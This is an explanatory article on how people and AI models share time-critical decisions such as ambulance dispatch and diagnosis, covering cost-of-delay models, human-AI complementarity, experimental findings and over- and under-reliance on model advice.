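# Human-AI teaming in time-critical decisions

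## What makes a decision time-critical

In human-AI teaming, a person shares a task with an AI model, a system that has learned from data to predict, classify, recommend or act. Some of the decisions they now share must be made in seconds or minutes, such as which ambulance to send, when to brake, whether an aircraft on a radar screen is hostile, whether to cut an infected computer off from its network, or what to strike in a war. The central question in designing such a team is where human judgement should enter. A person might judge the case before or after the model gives its advice, judge only some of the cases, hold a veto, or do all the judging beforehand by setting rules that the machine follows once the crisis starts. Which of these works depends a good deal on how much time there is and how much harm each second of delay does.

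A decision is time-critical when waiting for more information or thinking longer would itself cause a large loss. Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, express this loss as the drop in the outcome's expected value as the decision maker delays. They describe three common patterns of loss. Under urgency, every moment of delay lowers the value of the outcome, as when a patient is bleeding. Under a deadline, delay causes little or no loss up to some moment and a large loss after it. Under an uncertain deadline, nobody knows when that moment will come. For example, a fire commander with a crew inside a burning house knows that the floor may give way but can only guess when.

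The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which acting still helps. The alarm, the decision and the action must all fit within it. Suppose a pump in a chemical plant starts to overheat and will seize in 90 seconds. If the alarm takes 20 seconds to reach an operator and the shutdown takes 25, the operator has 45 seconds to decide. If a model takes 15 of those seconds to produce its advice, the operator has 30 left to use it.

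The definition is harder to apply when nobody saw the trouble begin. If a neighbour finds a man unconscious at the foot of his stairs, the injury may be a minute old or three hours old, and most of the time in which treatment could help may already have passed. Horvitz and Seiver deal with this by averaging the harm from further delay over the possible ages of the injury, weighting each by its probability. The age matters because, in the curves that trauma experts gave them, the chance of survival falls at a changing rate, so the harm from another ten minutes' delay depends on how many minutes have already passed.

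Time pressure depends on how much time a decision requires relative to the time available. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, define it as the urgency to decide within a limited period, but a thirty-second limit puts more pressure on someone who needs sixty seconds than on someone who needs five. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents. They distinguished time pressure from decision speed, since a commander may decide quickly simply because the answer is obvious. They rated pressure by the state of the fire, on a four-point scale from a stable incident to a threatened loss of life, and put 95 of 156 decisions in the top two grades.

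### The cost of waiting

Thinking longer usually lowers the chance of a mistake, and meanwhile the situation gets worse. The total expected loss from deciding at time t puts both on one scale:

L(t) = C × e(t) + W(t)

Here C is the loss from an error, e(t) is the chance of error when deciding at time t, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The best time to decide is when L(t) is smallest.

In an invented example, a person's error rate is 30% after 10 seconds, 20% after 30 seconds and 17% after 60 seconds, and each error carries a penalty of 100 units.

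| Decide at | Expected cost of error | Total if waiting costs 0.2 a second | Total if waiting costs 1 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 26 | 50 |
| 60 seconds | 17 | 29 | 77 |

Of the three moments, 30 seconds is best at the lower penalty for waiting, and 10 seconds is best at the higher one. Thinking from 10 to 30 seconds reduces the expected loss from error by 10 units, or 0.5 units a second. Continuing from 30 to 60 seconds reduces it by only 3 more units, or 0.1 units a second. Waiting until 30 seconds is therefore worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.5 units a second, and continuing to 60 is worthwhile only if it is below 0.1. The best timing depends only on the ratio of the penalty for an error to the penalty for waiting. If the penalties are 1,000 units for an error and 1 unit for each second of waiting, deciding at 30 seconds and deciding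 at 60 seconds have the same total expected loss.

An uncertain deadline can make it best to decide much earlier. Suppose the same person loses nothing by waiting before the deadline but loses 100 by missing it. If the deadline is certain to fall at 50 seconds, the person should decide at 30, with an expected loss of 20. If it is instead equally likely to fall at any time between 20 and 80 seconds, the average is still 50, but deciding at 30 carries a one-in-six chance of being too late, and the expected loss rises to about 33. Deciding at 10 is then better, with an expected loss of 30 even though the person makes more mistakes.

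Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, built this tradeoff into a program called Protos and ran it on simplified medical cases. In one, a patient has either a life-threatening respiratory disorder, which calls for dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction that mostly clears up with minor treatment. Protos computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of the serious disorder, and the bounds narrow as it runs. Before each further step, it compares the step's expected benefit with the harm from the delay, and it stops once the benefit is no longer greater. When harm grew quickly with delay, it stopped after 20 seconds. When harm grew more slowly, it ran for 40 seconds, by which time the bounds had ruled out ventilation. Both runs ended in the same recommendation. These demonstrations on chosen cases show how the method works, but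 not how much good it would do on a ward. The case also shows something the formula above doesn't, which is that delay can change which action is right. Ventilation helps less the later it starts, so the probability of the serious disorder needed to justify its dangers rises as time passes.

The most likely problem doesn't always determine how much time is available. Horvitz and Seiver ran their diagnostic model on the case of an unconscious motorcyclist. Its leading diagnosis was a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed typically makes little difference. But it also gave a probability of 0.1 to bleeding inside the skull, where speed makes a large difference, and that was the reason to move the patient at once. Their reasoning uses the expected cost of delayed action, which is the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. This measures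 only the value lost by waiting. The value of anything learned in the extra time is counted separately, in the falling e(t).

### Real deadlines and imposed ones

A deadline can come from the situation itself or from a rule. For years, a rule gave English ambulance services eight minutes to reach any "red" 999 call, a category that included nearly half of all calls. For all but the most urgent calls, the official response clock started when the call handler had identified the problem, when a vehicle was on its way, or when 60 seconds had passed, whichever came first. In the University of Sheffield's *How we remodelled ambulance services in England*, the researcher Janette Turner says that closer to 10% of callers have a life-threatening emergency.

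Ambulance dispatchers in England used to send a vehicle at 60 seconds whether or not anyone knew what was wrong, and they often sent several and cancelled the surplus. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a paper for the health service's board, reports that call handlers had identified the problem in only 5% of calls in the large second tier of red calls within 60 seconds, but in 72% within 240 seconds. From 2015, a growing number of services therefore gave their handlers longer, with 240 seconds as the eventual limit. The clock for red calls then started a minute later on average, but the average time from call to arrival did not change, because fewer wasted journeys left more vehicles free.

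In *Ambulance Response Programme*, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) independently evaluated the change by comparing pilot services with four that had not yet adopted it. Excluding effects that followed automatically from the longer assessment, 23 of 30 indicators improved. They estimated that the whole country would gain about 10,000 free vehicles a week. The services identified no harm to patients from the change across more than 10 million calls, which is reassuring but depends on services noticing and reporting harm.

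The response-time clock did not change for cardiac arrest, where the deadline is real. Handlers opened each call with three questions about consciousness and breathing. If the patient was not breathing, or was unconscious with noisy breathing, they sent an ambulance at once. For most other conditions, there is little evidence that minutes matter. Turner and colleagues cite a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, which found no difference in death rates when help took longer than eight minutes. Hansen, Rehn and colleagues (2023), in *Ambulance and Helicopter Response Times in Emergency Medical Services*, also find little to justify the shortest possible response outside specific conditions. They count trauma among the exceptions, but the American research in the Sheffield review found no link between response time and survival after injury, so it is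 still unclear how real the deadline is for trauma.

Even a real deadline can sometimes be postponed. One commander whom Klein and colleagues interviewed faced a chemical plant fire near storage tanks. Foam is the right way to smother a chemical fire, but the tanks were heating up and might explode, so he cooled them with water before using foam. Paramedics face a similar choice between treating a patient at the scene and driving straight to hospital. Horvitz and Seiver subtract the time a treatment takes from the time it saves. If a treatment takes 5 minutes and has the same effect as taking 12 minutes off the time the injury has been doing damage, it gains 7 minutes (the numbers are again only for illustration).

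Slowing the losses from delay can reduce the total loss more than deciding faster does. For the person in the table, when waiting adds 1 unit of loss a second, the lowest total loss was 40. Doubling the person's speed, so that each error rate arrives in half the time, lowers it to 35. If the person's speed stays the same but some immediate measure adds 5 units of loss and cuts the loss from waiting to 0.2 units a second, the person decides at 30 seconds and the total loss is 31.

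### What pressure does to judgement

People under time pressure focus on the most striking cues, neglect the rest, and trade accuracy for speed. According to a research review by Neerincx and colleagues, this happens because people gather evidence until they reach a threshold for deciding, and a short deadline lowers that threshold. Stress also impairs memory and makes people more likely to stick with their first choice.

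Stress impairs some skills more than others, which matters when dividing work between people and AI. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians, who spoke of falling back to the level of their training. The researchers compare this with an earlier experiment in which paramedics handled a simulated cardiac case. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse.

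Reading extra information takes up time needed for the decision, so providing more of it doesn't always help. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes this problem at NASA's Mission Control, where flight engineers monitored the space shuttle's engines on screens crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages. If an engine faltered during a burn, the engineers had to choose quickly between continuing, stopping and rerouting fuel, and a wrong choice could lead to the loss of the engine or the shuttle. To help them, a system called Vista, in service from 1993, ranked the possible faults by probability and the possible actions by expected value. Its designers then worked on showing extra data only when the likely improvement in the decision outweighed the time spent reading it.

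Experts still often do well under pressure, and the best-known explanation of how comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. His team studied 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average, and expected them to compare a couple of options. The commanders' reports showed signs of side-by-side comparison in fewer than 12% of the 156 decisions. In more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical and immediately knew the usual response. Klein and colleagues call this recognition-primed decision making. The commander starts with a single workable option, imagines carrying it out if there is time, and moves on to another only if the first seems to fail.

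Noticing that a situation does not fit a familiar pattern can be as useful as recognizing one that does. One officer led his men into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the seat of the fire. The water did not have the usual effect, and the house was very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers attributed his decision to a combination of heat, sound and water that did not fit what he expected.

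Those figures come from interviews about remembered incidents, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternative that made a moment count as a "decision". The figures describe how commanders believe they decide, and don't show how often quick recognition is right. In one case in the same study, recognition was often not enough. A fire at a pumping station burned for nearly a week and was beyond anything the local firefighters had dealt with. In 12 of the 22 decisions, they had to deliberate between options or invent one, often in consultations that lasted hours.

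Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe two conditions for trusting intuitive recognition. The environment must offer cues that are reliably related to the outcome, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does. A firefighter in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding does not, however many house fires he has fought. He may still feel just as sure as the nurses. People cannot tell whether their own hunches come from skill or from a mental shortcut, so a team that lets the person overrule the machine whenever the person feels certain is relying on a poor guide to accuracy.

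### Four stages, five arrangements

A decision has four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. At each stage the machine can do none, some, or all of the work, and engineers call this share the level of automation. The level can differ from stage to stage. Vista gathered and interpreted the shuttle's data and suggested actions, but the flight engineers chose what to do.

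There are five main ways to divide these stages when time is short, and a single emergency call can involve all of them. A man rings to say that his wife has collapsed. She does not answer him and is making a snoring noise, which may be breathing or the gasping that can follow cardiac arrest. Suppose the ambulance centre has a model that estimates the probability of cardiac arrest from the sound and words of a call.

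Under advice, the call-taker sees the model's estimate on screen for every call, weighs it and decides. Reading the estimate takes a few seconds each time, and the call-taker may over-rely on the model by following it when it is wrong.

An alert appears only when the estimate passes a threshold. The call-taker handles the wife's call as usual until a warning of possible cardiac arrest appears. Researchers in Copenhagen ran a trial of this approach on real calls. The approach saves reading time, but the call-taker may take a blank screen to mean that cardiac arrest has been ruled out.

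With deferral, the system handles some calls itself and passes the others to a person. It sends an ambulance when a cardiac arrest is nearly certain and refers a caller with a sprained ankle to a nurse. The wife's call, with perhaps a 45% chance of cardiac arrest, goes to the call-taker, who can give it full attention but has to take over partway through.

In machine action under veto, the software acts first and a person can then cancel. For example, the software might assign the nearest ambulance as soon as the estimate passes 30% and give the call-taker a veto window of 15 seconds to cancel. This works for ambulances because they can turn round, so a mistaken dispatch does little harm. It suits missiles much less well.

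With advance delegation, a person makes the judgement months earlier, without time pressure. The centre's medical director decides that the machine may send an ambulance on its own to any patient who is unconscious with noisy breathing, as long as two other ambulances remain free. The three opening questions in England were similar, except that call handlers asked them and no learned model was involved. The outcome now depends on how the rule is worded. A rule that covered only patients who are "not breathing" would have missed the wife, since her husband can hear her breathing.

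The arrangements differ greatly in what happens if the call-taker is distracted for half a minute. Under advice or an alert, no ambulance moves, and under deferral, the wife's call is one of those that wait. Under a veto or advance delegation, the ambulance is already on its way. But ambulances are also on their way to every other caller who met the threshold and did not need one, and if there are many of those, the centre has recreated the problem that English dispatchers had with their 60-second clock.

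## When a person and a model together beat either alone

Involving a person in a fast decision takes time, so it is worth doing only if the person improves the result. A person and a model show complementarity when they do better together than the better of the two does alone. Many studies apply an easier test, which is whether people do better with a model's help than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this augmentation and describe an experiment that showed augmentation without complementarity. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI system's advice, but the system alone was right 73% of the time. A bird-classification task with the same design showed both, with people scoring 81% alone, the system 73% alone, and the two together 90%.

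Augmentation, meaning that the person does better with the model than without it, is easy to achieve when the model is more accurate than the person. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the person could simply follow the advice every time, and it is then hard to see why the person is needed, except for ethical or legal reasons. An ambulance service that must employ human call-takers for such reasons mainly wants to know whether advice improves their performance. A service that is considering letting software send ambulances by itself needs to compare the performance of the call-takers alone, the software alone, and the two together.

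### Why two judges might beat one

The argument for pairing a person with a model has three premises: the two make different errors, someone can tell which of them is right in a given case, and there is time to use that knowledge.

Suppose a model and an operator each judge whether an aircraft is hostile, and the model is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%. The most that combining their judgments can add to the model's accuracy is the share of cases in which the model is wrong and the operator is right. If their errors are independent, that share is 8%, so a referee who always picked the right answer when either gave it would reach 98%. If the operator also gets wrong every case that the model gets wrong, the share is zero and the referee would reach only 90%.

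A person and a model can make different errors because they have different information or different abilities, according to *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). For example, a call-taker may remember that someone called from the same address an hour ago, while the model has no record of that call. When both have the same audio of noisy breathing, the model may classify it better because it was trained on thousands of recordings.

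In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much errors differed between people and image-recognition networks labelling 4,800 pictures with varying amounts of visual noise. On some pictures, at most one of six people was right and at least four of five networks were. On others, all six people were right and at most one network was. The estimated correlation between underlying confidence scores was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. A person and a network together usually did very well compared with two people or two networks, but AlexNet, a weak older network, sometimes helped a person less than a second person did.

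The AlexNet result follows from the way accuracy and correlation interact. In the model that Steyvers and colleagues use, each judge receives a noisy signal, and its strength measures how clearly it separates the right label from the wrong ones. If the person's signal has strength h, the machine's has strength m, and the correlation between them is ρ, the best possible combination has strength r, where

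r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

For a choice between two labels, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Person alone | Machine alone | Correlation | Best possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.1% | 92.1% | 0.7 | 93.7% |
| 92.1% | 92.1% | 0.4 | 95.5% |
| 76.0% | 92.1% | 0.4 | 92.3% |
| 76.0% | 92.1% | 0 | 94.3% |

At a correlation of 0.4, combining the judgments of two equally good judges gains more than three points. When the person is much weaker than the model, the gain is 0.2 points even with perfect combination, so a weaker partner has to be more independent to be useful.

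### Combining two opinions

To benefit from a disagreement, the team needs some sign of who is more likely to be right in that case. The usual sign is confidence, usually combined as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. If two judges err independently and both answers were equally likely at the start, their log-odds add when they agree and subtract when they disagree.

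If a model is right 90% of the time and an operator is right 80% of the time, their log odds of being right are 2.20 and 1.39. When they agree, the log odds add up to about 3.6, which corresponds to a 97% chance that they are right. When they disagree, the difference is 0.81 in favour of the model's answer, which corresponds to a 69% chance that the model is right. The operator's vote therefore affects how sure the team should be, but without any sign of confidence, the team should choose the model's answer in both cases, and its accuracy stays at 90%.

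Suppose the operator feels sure about half the cases and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, for an average of 80%. The model is right on 90% of both halves. When the operator is sure, the log-odds of the operator being right are 2.94, compared with 2.20 for the model, so the pair should use the operator's answer. When the operator is unsure, the operator's log-odds fall to 0.62, so the pair should use the model's answer. The pair is then right on 95% of one half and 90% of the other, or 92.5% overall. The whole gain comes from following the operator on the sure cases and the model on the rest, since neither has become more accurate.

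Haste can easily erase this gain. It may make the operator less accurate without making them feel less sure. If the operator's accuracy on the sure half falls to 85%, a sure answer is worth only 1.73, and the pair does best by always using the model's answer, which brings its accuracy back to 90%. If the team still lets the operator overrule the model whenever the operator feels sure, accuracy falls to 87.5%, below that of the model alone.

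A team can lose its advantage even when the operator isn't rushed. Suppose the cases that feel easy to the operator are also easy for the model, so that the model is right on 97% of the half the operator is sure about and 83% of the rest. The model still averages 90%, but it is now more accurate than the operator in both halves, so the operator's confidence doesn't help decide whose answer to use.

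A confidence score from the model can preserve some of the gain from teaming. Suppose the model gives half the cases a high score and is right on 99% of them, and gives the other half a low score and is right on 81%. Suppose also that high and low scores are spread evenly over the cases where the operator is sure and those where the operator is unsure. The operator should then overrule the model only when the operator is sure and the model's score is low. The pair is right on 93.5% of cases when the operator has time to think, and still on 91% when haste has cut the accuracy of the operator's sure answers to 85%. The same arithmetic can be applied to deferral.

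All this assumes that stated confidence matches accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right 49.9% of the time and an AI system about 70%. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points for the people and 18 for the AI. Corrections learned from other cases with known answers cut the gap to 4 or 5 points for the people and 5 to 8 for the AI. But good calibration is not enough, because someone who is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet gives a partner no way to tell the good answers from the bad. The people in that study did somewhat better than this. The average squared gap between their corrected confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.222, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% every time.

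Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical procedure to combine human and model judgments. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the procedure learned from pictures with known labels how much weight to give each rating. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts the method to language models, measuring a model's confidence by how predictable the text of each possible answer is to it. In most workplaces, though, the person sees the model's output and combines it with their own judgment unaided.

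People who combine their own judgment with a model's can count shared evidence twice, a mistake that the formula avoids. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that someone who used advice ideally could never do worse for having it, so any harm must come from misuse, such as this double counting. Suppose again that the operator makes every mistake the model makes, and errs on another 10% of cases as well. The two agree on 90 cases in 100 and are right in 80 of those, or 89%. An operator who assumed that their errors were independent would put that figure at 97%, and might strike an aircraft because of the agreement, even though it had not made the model's answer any more likely to be right.

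The proof also does not account for time spent waiting. In the invented example used earlier, an error meant a loss of 100 units, so an improvement from 90% to 92.5% accuracy is worth 2.5 units. If each second of waiting loses 1 unit, the team should wait at most 2.5 seconds longer for the operator than for the model. If each second loses 0.2 units, the limit is 12.5 seconds. If the model answers after one second and the operator after ten, the pair does better than the model alone at the lower rate and worse at the higher one, although accuracy is the same in both cases.

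### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64, which is evidence of augmentation. They did not show complementarity, because they scored 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

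The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results for bird classification and hotel reviews are consistent with this. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. People working with the AI came within 5 points of that on the birds but fell 19 points short on the reviews. However, the explanation is a hypothesis formed after seeing the results, and two tasks are too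 few to test it.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its confidence, made no significant difference on average. This is surprising if combinations work because of confidence, though a confidence score helps only people who know how reliable it is. The type of task mattered more. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or the model alone in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as they do in most time-critical decisions. They did better in tasks such as writing, though the average gain (g = 0.19) was not statistically significant.

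The AI in these experiments is at least three years old. Models have improved greatly since, so more tasks today probably belong to the group in which the AI outperformed the person and the combination did worse than the AI alone. The experiments also barely tested some ways of sharing a decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues classified the designs of the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026). Only 2 of the 370 effect sizes came from designs in which the system acted unless a person vetoed it, and only 4 from designs in which it offered advice just when it assessed that advice was necessary. Every one came from a laboratory or online task in which participants had one thing to do at a time. The poor average result for advice is therefore a weak reason to reject alerts or vetoes in an ambulance centre.

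### Learning when to trust the model

Participants in these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which means showing people the correct answer, usually after each case.

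Feedback was associated with better results when people also saw explanations. When people had both, the combination beat the better partner by 0.30. When they had explanations but no feedback, it fell short by 0.31. This loss is fairly well established, with a 95% credible interval from 0.11 to 0.48. The gain is uncertain because its interval runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48 and the estimate is based on 24 effect sizes. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

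Feedback could make explanations useful. Suppose an AI system labels a bird a gull and highlights the water behind it. If participants then learn that the bird was a pigeon, they can be wary the next time the system highlights water. Without that feedback, they may find the explanation convincing and trust the system more.

However, the evidence is correlational. No study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason. When Berger and colleagues added each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to the analysis alongside feedback, the direction of the effects stayed the same. They also found, in three studies with data on each successive case, that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

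It is hard to learn when to trust a model during emergency work. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning, and a call-taker may never hear what the ambulance crew found. A service that wants its staff to learn this would have to send them hospital findings or have them practise on recorded calls with known outcomes. Either way, staff have to form much of their judgement about the model before the emergency in which they need it.

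### Does a deadline change who is better?

A time limit may affect the person more than the model. Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *The PERFORM Study*, gave 60 multiple-choice cases in obstetrics and gynaecology to 24 trainee doctors in Messina and to eight language models available in 2024. On the 40 cases without a time limit, the trainees scored 73.2% and the models 76.9%. On the 20 with a limit, the trainees scored 49.6% and the models 67.5%, so the models' lead grew from about 4 points to about 18.

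The trainees' scores may have fallen partly because the timed questions were harder. The models' scores also fell, although the drop could be chance, and a time limit set for humans should hardly affect software that answers in seconds. To correct for difficulty, the researchers multiplied the trainees' timed score by 1.139, the ratio of the models' untimed score to their timed score. This raises the trainees' timed score to 56.5%, still almost 17 points below their untimed score. If the models' drop is a fair measure of difficulty, time pressure caused most of the trainees' drop.

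The comparison depended on experience, and fifth-year trainees did about as well over the whole test as the three best models. This pairing therefore looks the most promising for complementarity, but the trainees and those models tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.67. That suggests fewer cases in which one partner could correct the other, although this correlation measures something different from the one in the formula of Steyvers and colleagues and can't be used in it directly.

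Martinelli and colleagues also report how "integration" with AI would change trainees' scores in each year of training, from a gain of 29.7 points in the first year to a loss of 2.1 in the fifth. Their methods describe no test in which trainees answered with a model's help, so these figures seem to be estimates based on separate scores for trainees and models. They also measure augmentation, the improvement over the trainee alone, and a first-year trainee could improve greatly by copying a top model's answers. Judging whether a trainee could improve on that model under a deadline would require knowing whether the answers the trainee felt sure of stayed accurate, but the study's outcome measures don't include trainees' confidence.

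### When the model is far ahead

The gap between doctors and AI has since become much wider on some tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a medical case step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the file lacks a result, that model invents a realistic one, so that a missing answer does not hint that the question was irrelevant. In MAI-DxO, a language model simulates a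 panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

In the new results, MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study that used the records of real emergency patients in Boston instead of simulations. At three moments between triage and admission, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

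If the physician's and the system's errors on the emergency cases are independent, the physician is right and the system wrong in 9.4% of cases, and the system is right and the physician wrong in 42.4%. When only one of them is right, the odds are therefore 4.5 to 1 that it is the system. On the journal's difficult cases, where the physicians could use references, the odds are nearly 9 to 1. A physician who overrules the system needs a reason strong enough to overcome those odds, and feeling fairly sure is unlikely to be enough. Still, the physician would be well worth having if there were a reliable way to identify the almost one in ten emergency patients for whom only the physician is right.

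Nobody knows yet whether a physician and the system together would do better than either alone. The earlier comparison tested the system against individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. If the study reports results case by case, it could show how often physicians are right when the system is wrong, and whether their confidence helps identify those cases.

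The test also had no time limit. Nori and colleagues charged each participant in dollars for visits and tests, and used this cost as a rough proxy for other burdens, including the wait for results. A score achieved by ordering tests one after another may not hold when a decision is due in two minutes and laboratory results take forty. Physicians would also do worse, since they would have no time to look anything up.

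Even a physician who diagnoses much less accurately than the model can supply information that it lacks. The case file in the test already contained the findings, but on a ward someone has to notice them. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to a dangerous infection, and a nurse reports a rash that is six times as common in patients with the infection as in those without it. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to 9:1, which makes the probability 90%. The nurse doesn't need to know what the rash means, only to judge that it is worth reporting. The nurse makes that judgement before the model gives its advice, and doesn't have to match the model at diagnosis.

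Dividing the work in this way is one of the main ideas in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026). Its framework treats a team's reasoning, memory and attention as tasks to distribute between people and AI. Gonzalez and colleagues advise designers to set goals and limits, give each partner a role, direct attention and questioning, build up shared knowledge, and keep training and evaluating the team. In Carnegie Mellon University's account, *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, co-author Anita Williams Woolley says AI should expand what people can notice and remember while people provide "context, judgment, and accountability".

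The framework is a design proposal, and very few experiments have tested fixed roles. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combinations beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

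## Relying too much or too little on a model when time is short

When a person makes the final decision, the model's accuracy helps only if the person uses its output well. People can over-rely on the model by following it when it is wrong, which much of the literature calls automation bias, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right.

Over-reliance on a model can lead someone to act wrongly or miss something. Suppose a model monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A call-taker who trusts a false alert and tells the caller to start chest compressions makes an error of commission. If the model doesn't detect a real arrest, and the call-taker assumes there isn't one because no alert appeared, the call-taker makes an error of omission.

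Even specialists can rely far too much or far too little on a model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

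An eye-tracking study in the same review measured omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers went through 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers included many AI errors in the test.

Neither laziness nor a special awe of machines explains well why people follow a model's wrong advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers describe nurses who misclassified emergencies after seeing misleading predictions, including cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Their analyses suggest that the nurses were still making an effort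 but could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

### When more reliance is better

A person who follows a model more often will usually adopt more of its errors, but may still make better decisions. Suppose a hurried radar operator identifies 70% of aircraft correctly, a model identifies 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 of every 100 aircraft, and the model will be right on 27 of those. The table shows the operator's final accuracy if the operator switches to the model's answer in some share of the disagreements, chosen at random. It also shows the results for a model that is right only 60% of the time.

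| Model's accuracy | Operator never switches | Switches in a third of disagreements | Switches in two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 60% | 70% | 66.7% | 63.3% |

With the 90% accurate model, an operator who switches to the model's answer twice as often adopts twice as many model errors, 4.7 in every 100 cases instead of 2.3. Accuracy still rises because the operator also corrects twice as many of their own mistakes. When there are two possible answers, switching more often helps if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements. The 90% accurate model is right in 79% of them, and the 60% accurate model in 39%.

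The operator can also improve by choosing better when to switch. With the 90% model, an operator who switches in two thirds of the cases where the model is right, but only one third of those where it is wrong, reaches 85.7%. Haduong and Smith (2024) measure this with two rates in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. The first is how often people who started with a wrong answer accept right advice, which falls as under-reliance grows. The second is how often people who started with a right answer keep it against wrong advice, which falls as over-reliance grows. Haste could lower both rates at once, and a single figure for "reliance" would not show this.

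### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a call-taker estimates a 40% chance of cardiac arrest, the model estimates 80%, and the call-taker settles on 60%. The weight given to the model's advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. Staying at 40% would give a weight of 0, and moving to 80% would give 1. Moving away from the model's estimate, to 35%, would give a negative weight, and moving past it, to 90%, would give 1.25. If the call-taker's first estimate equals the model's, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

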